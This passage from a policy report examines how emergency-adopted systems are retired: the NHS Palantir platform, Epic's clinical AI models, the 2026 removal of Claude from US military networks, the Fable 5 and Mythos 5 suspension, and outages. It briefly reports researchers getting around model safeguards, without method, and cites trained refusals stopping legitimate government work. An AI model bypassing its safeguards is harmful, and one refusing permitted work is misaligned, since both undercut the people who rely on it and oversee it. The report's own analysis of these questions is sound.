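In April 2026, however, while the contract was under review, a minister confirmed that the government expected every NHS provider to join the platform and start using its core products by 2028/29, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). That financial year and the contract both end in March 2029. Unless ministers change the target, the last hospitals to join could be learning to use Palantir's version just as it is due to be withdrawn.

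The timetable for the replacement is tight too. If the tender starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months, it will finish in about January 2029, leaving two months to move. If it starts in December 2027, it will finish after the contract ends. The support period could cover the gap, but so could another extension. A coalition of campaigners wants the NHS to write its exit plan now instead of waiting for a new supplier, according to Doctors' Association UK's *Palantir* (2026). An early plan would help whichever company wins the tender.

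The pandemic gave Palantir its first NHS work, and that experience may have helped it win the later competition. This does not prove that the emergency led to the platform, since the NHS's scattered records were a problem long before Covid-19 and a government might have bought something similar anyway. The case is better evidence of how ordinary dependence builds up after an emergency, through late tenders and targets for wider use.

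### A crisis that switched an alert off

Epic, whose software holds patient records at many American hospitals, also supplies predictive models that hospitals can turn on in that software. One of these, the Deterioration Index, scores patients from 0 to 100 by their risk of becoming seriously worse. More than 100 hospitals had the index. In April 2020 the health news site STAT reported that dozens were using it on Covid-19 patients, although nobody yet knew how well it worked in those patients.

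Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the deterioration index on 392 Covid-19 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* (2021). In 103 of them, the patient died or needed intensive care or a ventilator. Of the patients who scored 68.8 or more, 74% went on to deteriorate in one of these ways, so the index could help doctors pick out a small group at high risk. But only 39% of the patients who deteriorated reached that score, so a hospital that relied on it as its alarm would have missed about 63 of the 103.

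In April 2020, the same hospital switched off another Epic model, which warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Samuel Finlayson and colleagues explain that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients so much that the model was producing spurious alerts. They call this dataset shift, meaning the patients a model is used on no longer resemble those in its training data. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, for instance, but many patients now had a fever because of Covid-19.

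Hospitals outside Michigan had the same problem. Andrew Wong and colleagues compared 24 American hospitals and found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled, when nurses had little time to check false ones.

Several things made it easier to stop using the sepsis model. Michigan had a committee responsible for clinical AI, with the authority to act. The fault was obvious to the staff who received the alerts. The model only gave advice, and doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis themselves. The hospital also lost little by switching it off. Wong and colleagues later tested the model on Michigan patients from 2018 and 2019 and found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

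In terms of the grid model, the pandemic raised the chance of failure, *p*, for a system with a low value, *v*, and a good fallback, a combination that favours stopping. An ambulance scheduler that handles every call could suffer the same kind of dataset shift but would be much harder to switch off. Michigan is a large teaching hospital whose researchers study these models, so a smaller hospital might have taken longer to recognise the fault.

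### Moving devices off emergency permission

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide what to do with thousands of products it had let onto the market quickly. Some had emergency use authorisations, which require evidence that a product may be effective, a lower standard than for ordinary approval. The FDA had also relaxed some ordinary rules, for example by letting manufacturers modify certain approved devices without a new review.

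The two kinds of permission ended differently. The authorisations depend on declarations by the health secretary under section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Those declarations are separate from the public health emergency, so the authorisations continued when it expired on 11 May 2023. In March 2023 guidance, the FDA said it planned to give 180 days' notice before the declarations for devices ended. A manufacturer that wanted to keep selling its device would have to apply for ordinary permission before the end date, and could generally continue selling while the FDA considered the application.

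Most of the relaxed rules for devices expired on a fixed date, 7 November 2023, 180 days after the emergency ended. Manufacturers had to apply for ordinary permission by then or stop distributing the product.

Some software gained ordinary clearance much earlier. CLEWICU, which predicts which intensive-care patients will deteriorate, received an emergency authorisation in 2020 and ordinary clearance in early 2021.

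The FDA's plan is a useful model for an emergency exemption for AI because it makes the supplier choose between a full review and withdrawal, and gives hospitals time to adjust. But it only covers products that needed emergency permission. Hospitals had turned on Epic's Deterioration Index without that permission, so the end of the FDA's emergency measures gave them no reason to reconsider it. The plan also addressed whether products met the normal standard, but did not require hospitals to show that they could manage without them.

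### Did law end these systems, or lack of use?

| System | Ending written in advance | Use when the decision came | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDSafe | Statute, with no fixed date | No uploads for 15 months | Decommissioned in August 2022 |
| TraceTogether | Statute, with no fixed date | Already suspended | Decommissioned in February 2024 |
| Israeli phone tracing | Temporary law with frequent renewals | Falling need after vaccination | Pandemic use ended, capability kept |
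| NHS Federated Data Platform | Contract with an exit in 2027 | Still spreading across hospitals | Extended to 2029 |
| Michigan sepsis alert | Not a factor in the decision | In daily use, but unreliable | Switched off in April 2020 |

Each of the two retired apps had a provision for ending it written in advance, a narrow purpose and little use by the time it closed. The written provision is the weakest of these three explanations for their retirement. Neither statute set a date, so a minister still had to decide, and both ministers did so when the app was no longer useful. The NHS contract also had a written exit, but the government did not use it.

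Countries without a special law retired their apps too. The NHS COVID-19 contact-tracing app for England and Wales closed in April 2023, and Germany put its Corona-Warn-App into hibernation that June. There are too few cases to separate the causes of these retirements, but low use may explain more than law does. The Australian and Singaporean laws more clearly affected the data, because they required officials to delete it and, in Australia, a regulator checked that they had.

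TraceTogether also shows why "use" needs careful definition. Nine in ten residents used it, but many did so because they could not enter a shopping centre without it. Once Singapore dropped that rule, people could stop using it without losing a service they wanted. The NHS platform may have far fewer users, but some of them rely on it to schedule operations, which hospitals must do with or without a pandemic. Ambulance calls will also continue after an emergency ends.

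## War: removing Claude from the US military in 2026

In 2026 the US military removed Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, from its classified systems. This is the most direct evidence so far on removing an AI system that people rely on in an emergency. President Trump ordered the removal on 27 February. The next day the US began striking Iran, and the military used Claude in the strikes. In early October, about seven months after the order, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude.

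The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use it. Claude had not broken down or caused an accident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | US defence and intelligence agencies start using Claude |
| July 2025 | Anthropic wins a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" |
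| 24 February 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Claude but gives the military up to six months |
| 28 February | US strikes on Iran begin |
| 3–5 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon notifies the company |
| 6 March | A Pentagon memo requires removal within 180 days, by 2 September |
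| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| 2 April | A second memo restarts the 180 days, which moves the deadline to 29 September |
| 27 August | A California court rules against the government |
| 10 September | A senior official says about 90% of the move is complete |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules for the government |
| Early October | The Pentagon says its use of Claude has ended |
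| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

### What Claude did for the military

From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. Officials spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top-secret clearance, according to the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

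Most accounts describe Claude as the only AI model on the military's classified networks. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* counted two, but only Claude was a frontier model, one of the most capable available. A defence official told the outlet that Claude was the easiest to run on Amazon's cloud, which makes up the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud service. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, the company's rivals had also been slower to send engineers to work alongside military users (Fortune, 2026). In Arthur's model of competing technologies, early advantages like these can decide which technology wins.

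The US military mainly used Claude to go through large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise them faster than an analyst could, according to a source in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. It also used Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which military staff use to analyse intelligence and select targets. Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post, reported that Maven was helping to find and rank targets in Iran in real time.

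Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. He said people were still involved but AI was doing work that used to take days. His figures cover the whole process, so they don't isolate Claude's part. CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reported that it was unclear exactly how the military was using Claude in Iran.

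### The two limits

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a new platform for Pentagon staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could choose and attack a target without human input.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should have no say in how the military fights. It said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that its own policy, which allows waivers, already restricted fully autonomous weapons. Officials told Axios that clearing individual uses with a company would be unworkable. Michael also feared that a model might stop working during a mission. He offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing, but would not give a company a written promise that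 he thought could limit the military's ability to defend the country.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. It also thought AI surveillance could let the government assemble information about Americans in ways existing law did not anticipate. It rejected the Pentagon's compromise because it believed the legal wording would let the military disregard both limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to particular military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

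Michael's fear of a sudden failure had some basis because Anthropic trains its models to refuse certain tasks. These refusals had stopped government users more than once, according to the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). But Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely. The California court found that Anthropic had no access to the model once the military had installed it and could not directly see how the military was using it. The two limits existed only in the contract.

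The government's lawyers repeatedly cited one such episode from 2025, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which is more restricted than Claude Gov, and Anthropic helped adapt it to the agency's work. The episode shows that a trained refusal can interrupt legitimate work, but it is weak evidence of how often Claude Gov refused military tasks.

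### Why officials threatened both to compel supply and to ban it

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms by the evening of 27 February. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Congress passed that Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill them before anyone else's. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful disobedience is a crime. The Act protects companies that comply from legal claims by customers whose orders are delayed as a result. Other parts of the Act let the government pay companies to expand production. Most of the Act has an expiry date, which Congress has repeatedly extended.

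Presidents have used the Act to keep an essential supply going when the seller wanted to stop. During California's energy crisis in January 2001, gas companies feared that a nearly bankrupt utility would not pay them. President Clinton ordered them to keep selling to it, and President George W. Bush briefly continued the order. A government could make a similar argument to an AI developer that wanted to withdraw a model in wartime, even for safety reasons.

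It is less clear that the Act could have given the Pentagon what it wanted from Anthropic. The military already had Claude Gov and wanted it on different terms. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were such terms. The government could have replied that it was ordering an existing product and that removing a contractual limit required no new engineering. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have been harder to defend, because the retrained model would arguably be a new product. The Pentagon never used the Act against Anthropic, so no court had to decide these questions.

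Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other implied that Anthropic was a danger to it. The California court agreed that the threat to use the Act was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting and had not called the models unsafe.

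The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* gives a more coherent version of the government's position. It argues that a vendor who can withhold a critical technology, or set conditions on it, creates an operational risk even without meaning any harm. On that view, Claude was risky partly because the military needed it so much. The government's threats to use the Defense Production Act or to ban Claude would each have ended Anthropic's say over how the military used it. Under the Act the military would have kept the model, as Axios' *Scoop* pointed out, while under a ban it would have lost the model along with the limits. The two threats make sense together as bargaining, but much less sense as a judgement of whether Anthropic could be trusted, because a government has little reason to force a suspected saboteur to supply its army.

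### How six months became seven

Trump ordered civilian agencies to stop using Claude immediately, while the military got up to six months. This difference is evidence that officials thought the military could not stop at once.

Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a technology supplier that might sabotage or manipulate its products. The government had taken similar action against foreign companies such as Huawei. Hegseth first declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts.

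The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude during the phase-out. Anthropic's lawyers told the appeals court that this contradicted the claim of a security risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the company also wanted an orderly handover. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat operations.

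The memo of 6 March, from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set out how the phase-out would work and allowed exemptions beyond the deadline. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes her as limiting them to "rare and extraordinary circumstances". The work had to be mission-critical and directly support national security operations, with "no viable alternative". A unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve it.

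It is unclear whether she granted any. The design was strict, though, because it put the burden on the unit that wanted to keep the system, whereas with the American power plants it fell on the states that wanted a plant to close. But a unit could still meet the "no viable alternative" test by failing to prepare an alternative.

The deadline slipped twice, by 33 days in all. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and the March memo allowed until 2 September. In April Davies signed a second, almost identical memo that set the deadline 180 days from its own date. One important difference, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), was that the new version no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

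Passing the order down took up much of the 180 days. The Air Force did not issue its own instruction, which was less than a page long, until 21 May, 49 days into the period. Its research laboratory then wrote to contractors on 9 July, telling them to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September. A contractor that first learned of the order from that letter had 54 days to comply. An operator planning a shutdown date for a critical system should probably expect similar delays, even when the person in charge wants it done quickly.

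### How hard it was to leave

Before Trump's order, sources told Defense One that the military might need three months, or perhaps a year or longer, to get an equally powerful tool onto its classified networks. Staff would have to rearrange the data they fed to the models, work out new ways to share it with intelligence agencies, and check that the replacements behaved as expected. Another official told Axios that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle".

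Replacing Claude still looked slow after the order. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that sells to the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

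That Reuters report, which Air Force Times (2026) published on 19 March, has the fullest account from users, most of whom spoke anonymously. An IT contractor said career staff hated the order because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. One Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Maven contained prompts and workflows written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software as well as change the model.

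Some of this evidence shows preference more than dependence. Staff may be right that Claude gives better answers than xAI's Grok, but they may still be able to do their jobs with Grok. The same report describes people going back to Microsoft Excel to query large datasets, which was slower but shows that at least one task had a manual fallback. A senior official also told Reuters that developers should not have relied on a single tool.

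Expecting a reversal was another reason to delay. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to drag out the phase-out, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit fully to a rival or remove Claude in a way that made it quick to restore. This is the time-inconsistency problem in practice, because people who doubt that a shutdown order will last have less reason to carry it out.

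The Pentagon also did not know how much it used Claude. In late February, days before the ban, it was reportedly asking its commands to find out. Contractors had a similar problem, because software companies build on each other's products and a user may not know that an application relies on Anthropic. The big manufacturers were less exposed. Boeing's defence division had no active contracts with Anthropic, and Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models.

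### Two accounts of the end

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If that means at least two months, Maven had changed models by early July, a little over four months after Trump's order. Saunders's 12 to 18 months would then have been a large overestimate, at least for Maven, the military's best-known AI system.

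In early October the Pentagon said its use of Claude had ended. But sources told the BBC that Claude was still in Maven the week before, which seems to conflict with Michael's account.

Both accounts could be partly true. Maven is a large platform with many users, and Michael may have meant that its main functions had moved while some older workflows still used Claude. An exemption could also have kept Claude in a few places. Or one of the accounts may be wrong. Michael had a reason to present the change as quick and easy, and outsiders can't check what anonymous sources say about a classified system. His 90% figure is also hard to interpret because he didn't say whether he meant systems, users or tasks, and the last 10% could include the hardest ones. The military had probably replaced Claude in most of its classified work by late September, but the exact end date for Maven is uncertain.

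Accounts of the models' quality also conflict. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, so this comparison is mostly about features rather than models.

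### What the courts decided

In the August ruling, the judge found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. The judge also found that the designation broke the procurement law Hegseth had cited. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that the judge barred the government from enforcing the measures. But the judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have put Claude back into Maven.

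In its September ruling, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority thought the Pentagon had good grounds to doubt that Claude would perform as needed, partly because of a recent dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

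The wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement. The first defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person". But the courts also reached opposite conclusions about the government's motives, which the difference in wording can't explain.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

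### Leaving a vendor and giving up a function

The Pentagon left a vendor but kept the function that the vendor's model performed. Giving up that function would have been a very different test of whether a government can stop using AI.

To change vendors, the military needed another model of similar ability, permission to run it on classified networks, and time to rebuild prompts and workflows. To stop using AI for targeting altogether, it would have needed enough analysts to read the intelligence reports themselves, or commanders willing to strike fewer targets and wait longer for each. Claude proved substitutable, in Shelby's terms, but nobody has tested whether people could do the AI's share of the targeting work by older, slower methods.

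In the grid model, *f* is the fallback's share of the service. It was probably close to 1 once ChatGPT and Grok were running in Maven. With only human analysts as the fallback, it could have been much lower, especially at a thousand potential targets a day. The units that went back to Excel could have measured this by recording how much longer each task took. If any did, the Pentagon has not published the results.

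Changing vendors also would not fix a fault that most large language models share, such as inventing plausible details in a summary. According to the California court, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. If Claude had begun to misidentify targets because of a weakness common to such models, switching to ChatGPT might not have removed the danger. The Pentagon would then have had to choose between using a system it distrusted and fighting without one, a choice it avoided in 2026.

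Seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for an orderly replacement, but not for an emergency stop. Stanley's estimate implies that if someone had discovered a dangerous fault in the first week of March, replacing the tools in use in Iran would have taken at least a month. Until then, the military would have had to do without them or keep using them despite the risk.

The removal also had unusually strong backing from the president and the defence secretary. An official told Reuters that staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". A safety regulator trying to stop Claude would have had much less power over those staff, and would probably have had to overrule the defence secretary. So the case is good evidence that the head of an organisation can make staff give up a system they like, but weak evidence that an outside authority could.

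The war helped the officials who wanted to remove Claude, at least in court. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Judges could defer in the same way to a wartime order to keep an AI system running, so war seems to strengthen the position of whoever gives the order, whether it is to remove a system or to keep it.

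It is also too early to call the removal decommissioning in the strict sense. The California court noted in August that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model, in several sensitive areas. Michael called Mythos, which has powerful hacking abilities, a "national security moment", though MeriTalk reported that he ruled out taking Anthropic back as a Pentagon vendor. A settlement, a court ruling or a new administration could still reverse the removal, which would make it a long suspension.

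Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never again rely on one model, and it now plans to use several. That should make the next vendor easier to leave, whether because of a contract dispute or a fault in its model. But using several models does nothing to keep people able to work without any, and it may make that harder, because people have no reason to practise working without AI if the service never goes down. In the same week that Michael announced the 90% figure, another official told Vincent that members of the official's team now had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

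## Outages, sudden withdrawals and lost skills

The Pentagon took about seven months to move off Claude. In June 2026, users of two newer Claude models lost them in a single evening, so that case is better evidence of what happens when an AI system disappears without warning. The withdrawal caused little documented harm, probably because a slightly weaker model remained available. Outages that left people without a similar system have been much more disruptive. There is some evidence that people work less well unaided after getting used to AI, although the best-known study has serious weaknesses.

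### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disappeared and returned

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected cyber-defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards.

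According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Officials, however, told Axios that they had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. On either account, customers had less than five hours between the order and the cut-off, on a Friday evening.

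The models came back in stages. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency decided that its first changes were not good enough, according to an official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the safeguards were now sufficient for "certain trusted partners". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list at any time.

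The model with fewer safeguards returned first because the government knew who would use it. Semafor had also reported American concern that one of Anthropic's earlier partners was too close to China, which helps explain why the list began with American institutions. European officials complained that they now depended on decisions in Washington.

Fable 5 followed on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's new filter blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for some of its foreign partners. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of staged return, in which evidence is required before service resumes.

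### Did defenders suffer?

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported their fear that the order would weaken American defences. They argued that losing the models could slow people who find and fix software flaws before hackers exploit them. The legal scholar Peter Swire told Scientific American that banks and other critical infrastructure should be scanning their own systems with the best AI available.

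These were warnings about what might happen. Axios wrote that the loss had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of American allies, but gave no example of an attack that succeeded or a flaw that stayed open because of it. The industrial security company Dragos and the network company Cisco kept access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, as a substitute, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway.

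The lack of documented harm is only weak evidence that there was none. If a water company missed a flaw in June that it would have found with Mythos 5, nobody would know unless an attacker found the flaw later.

The effect on programmers is easier to measure. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who had used an older model, Opus 4.8, but never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) accepted within a week. Because Hua compared how the two groups changed over the same days, anything that slowed all developers equally would cancel out.

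Before the suspension, 82% of the first group's pull requests named Fable 5. During it, fewer than 1% did, and 75% named Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. The acceptance rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the data are consistent with no effect. The developers did not slow down either, opening 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension compared with 4.8 before the release.

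This measure could miss a lot, though. People had accepted almost 93% of the group's pull requests even before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample, 95% of accepted changes had been accepted by the person who proposed them. A developer could have spent an extra hour correcting Opus 4.8's mistakes, and the data wouldn't show it.

Only 27% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5 after it returned. Anthropic had limited how much of it subscribers could use and moved to charging for it separately after 7 July, and the new filter interrupted some ordinary coding. These changes may explain the low share, or most developers may not have missed the model.

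### Losing the assistant altogether

The June withdrawal was a switch between two good models, so it offers little evidence of how people work without one. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT came closer to that situation. The data-protection authority acted on 31 March, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used data on more than 8,000 developers in Italy and other European countries. It found that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days, then recovered.

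Part of that recovery probably came from developers regaining access to ChatGPT rather than adapting to work without it, because the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose in Italy at the same time. The size of the initial fall is also uncertain. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the ban, notes that a later analysis by Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' work, although the developers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced developers improved without ChatGPT.

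A small study from South Korea gives a better idea of what people do when they can't switch to another model. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Half were engineering or science students, and the others included a junior developer and an English teacher. One participant called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Some worked overtime or accepted a lower standard, such as sending emails in imperfect English. Others asked colleagues for help, which two of them found more useful than the AI.

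Several participants put work off until the four days were over. One said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment due. The study had only ten volunteers, chosen for their heavy use, so it cannot show how common this is, and Oh and colleagues did not measure output. But postponement probably makes many short outages look less disruptive than they are, because the work still has to be done later.

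### When hospitals' computers failed

Most outages of critical systems have involved ordinary software, and the largest recent one began with a security product. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world, which made them crash and restart. The company corrected the update in 78 minutes, but many computers that had already installed it needed repair by hand.

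*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) draws on scans of American hospitals' internet connections that the team was already running to detect ransomware attacks. They found disruption during the outage at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services that stopped responding, 239 were directly involved in patient care, such as those providing access to medical scans, patient records or fetal monitors. In the main set of internet scans, about 58% of the disruptions ended within six hours, while about 8% lasted more than two days.

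These figures measure network disruption, not its effect on patients. A hospital might have treated people normally while a connection was down, or struggled with crashed computers that the scans could not detect. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked their findings with the hospitals.

*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes how ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in rural North Carolina, responded to the outage. There were 8,647 crashes, on about 60% of its devices. Restarting fixed most of them, but technicians had to repair 729 by hand. Staff moved to computers that still worked, and nurses used mobile phones, which the hospitals had issued a few months earlier, to keep giving medicines safely. The command centre closed after about 27 hours.

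Dennis and colleagues, who work for ECU Health, credit planning and teamwork for keeping disruption low. They are probably right, but luck also helped. The update arrived just after midnight, when few people were logged in, so many of the servers behind the patient record were idle and were not affected. The plan also had a gap. The first reports came in at 1:30 a.m., but nobody told the executive on call for more than two hours.

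Longer outages have done more damage. When a cyberattack forces a hospital back to manual procedures, these last more than 24 days on average, according to Dennis and colleagues. The effects can spread to other hospitals, because ambulances take patients there instead. A review, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, describes a study of hospitals next to one under attack. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The study had few such patients (one survivor among 22 would give 4.5%), so the true effect could be much smaller. Even so, a city that switches off its ambulance scheduler should watch for harm in neighbouring cities as well as its own.

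### Cloud failures and the spare copy

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, disrupted companies from McDonald's to Epic Games for 15 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit After Outage Lasting 15 Hours* (2025). Two automated processes had interfered with each other and broken the internet addresses of one database service. Many other Amazon services relied on that database, and IncidentHub's *Major Cloud Outages of 2025* counts 141 affected services.

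The usual fallback for a cloud failure is another copy of the software in a different place. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) explains that applications running across several regions can continue when one fails. A copy in another region would not have helped anyone on 12 June 2026, because the order covered Fable 5 in every region.

War can also make a cloud outage more like a permanent removal. After drone strikes damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, the company told customers of its Bahrain region to recover their systems elsewhere. It expected a return to normal operations to "take several months", according to IncidentHub's *H1 2026 Cloud SaaS Reliability Report*.

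### Ukraine's grid in 2015

The best-known case of people taking over from a failed control system followed a cyberattack in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Hackers broke into three regional electricity companies in the west and centre of the country, took control of the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, which cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers, disabled equipment that carried commands to the substations, and flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers could not report the blackout.

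The companies stopped trying to use their control software and sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. They restored power everywhere within about six hours.

They could do this because the grid still had breakers that a person could operate, and staff who knew how. Security specialists noted at the time that some more heavily automated American utilities might have taken longer to restore power. Customers had power again in six hours because the companies accepted months of extra work. Two months later the control centres were still not fully working, and staff had to do by hand some of what the software had done before.

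The comparison with AI has limits. A breaker is either open or closed, and a worker standing next to it can see which. An AI scheduler makes thousands of small choices a day, and a dispatcher who takes over has to make all of them, though they are harder to check. Ukraine's crews were also resuming a task that people had done recently.

### Do people lose the skill?

A study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025 brought this question to wide attention. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible adenomas, growths that can become cancer, on the doctor's screen. The centres used the AI for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

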